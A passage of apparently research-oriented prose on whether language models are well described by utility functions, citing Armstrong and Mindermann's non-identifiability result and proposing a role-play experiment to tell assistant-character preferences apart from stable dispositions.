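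That condition needs to be tightened. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, so a description the condition forbids always exists. The *FAQ* elsewhere asks which utility function describes the system best. Answering that requires a standard for comparing descriptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that simplicity alone won't provide one.

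Training a model to be a helpful assistant also weakens the argument, because it rewards one character across nearly all prompts. The *FAQ* suggests that some of this character's values then stop depending on an explicit description in the prompt, though only to a small degree in the models of its time. The tendencies Wang and colleagues found could be of this kind. They couldn't compare their models with versions trained only to predict text, so they don't know which tendencies came from later training.

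The two views predict different choices when a model plays other characters. An experimenter could repeat the choice between professional tasks while the model plays an enthusiastic estate agent. If the model then chooses real-estate work, its earlier aversion probably belonged to the assistant character. If it still avoids real estate in this role and many others, even when the wording and order change, the aversion is a disposition that doesn't depend on the character. A purely conditional utility would then describe the model poorly.
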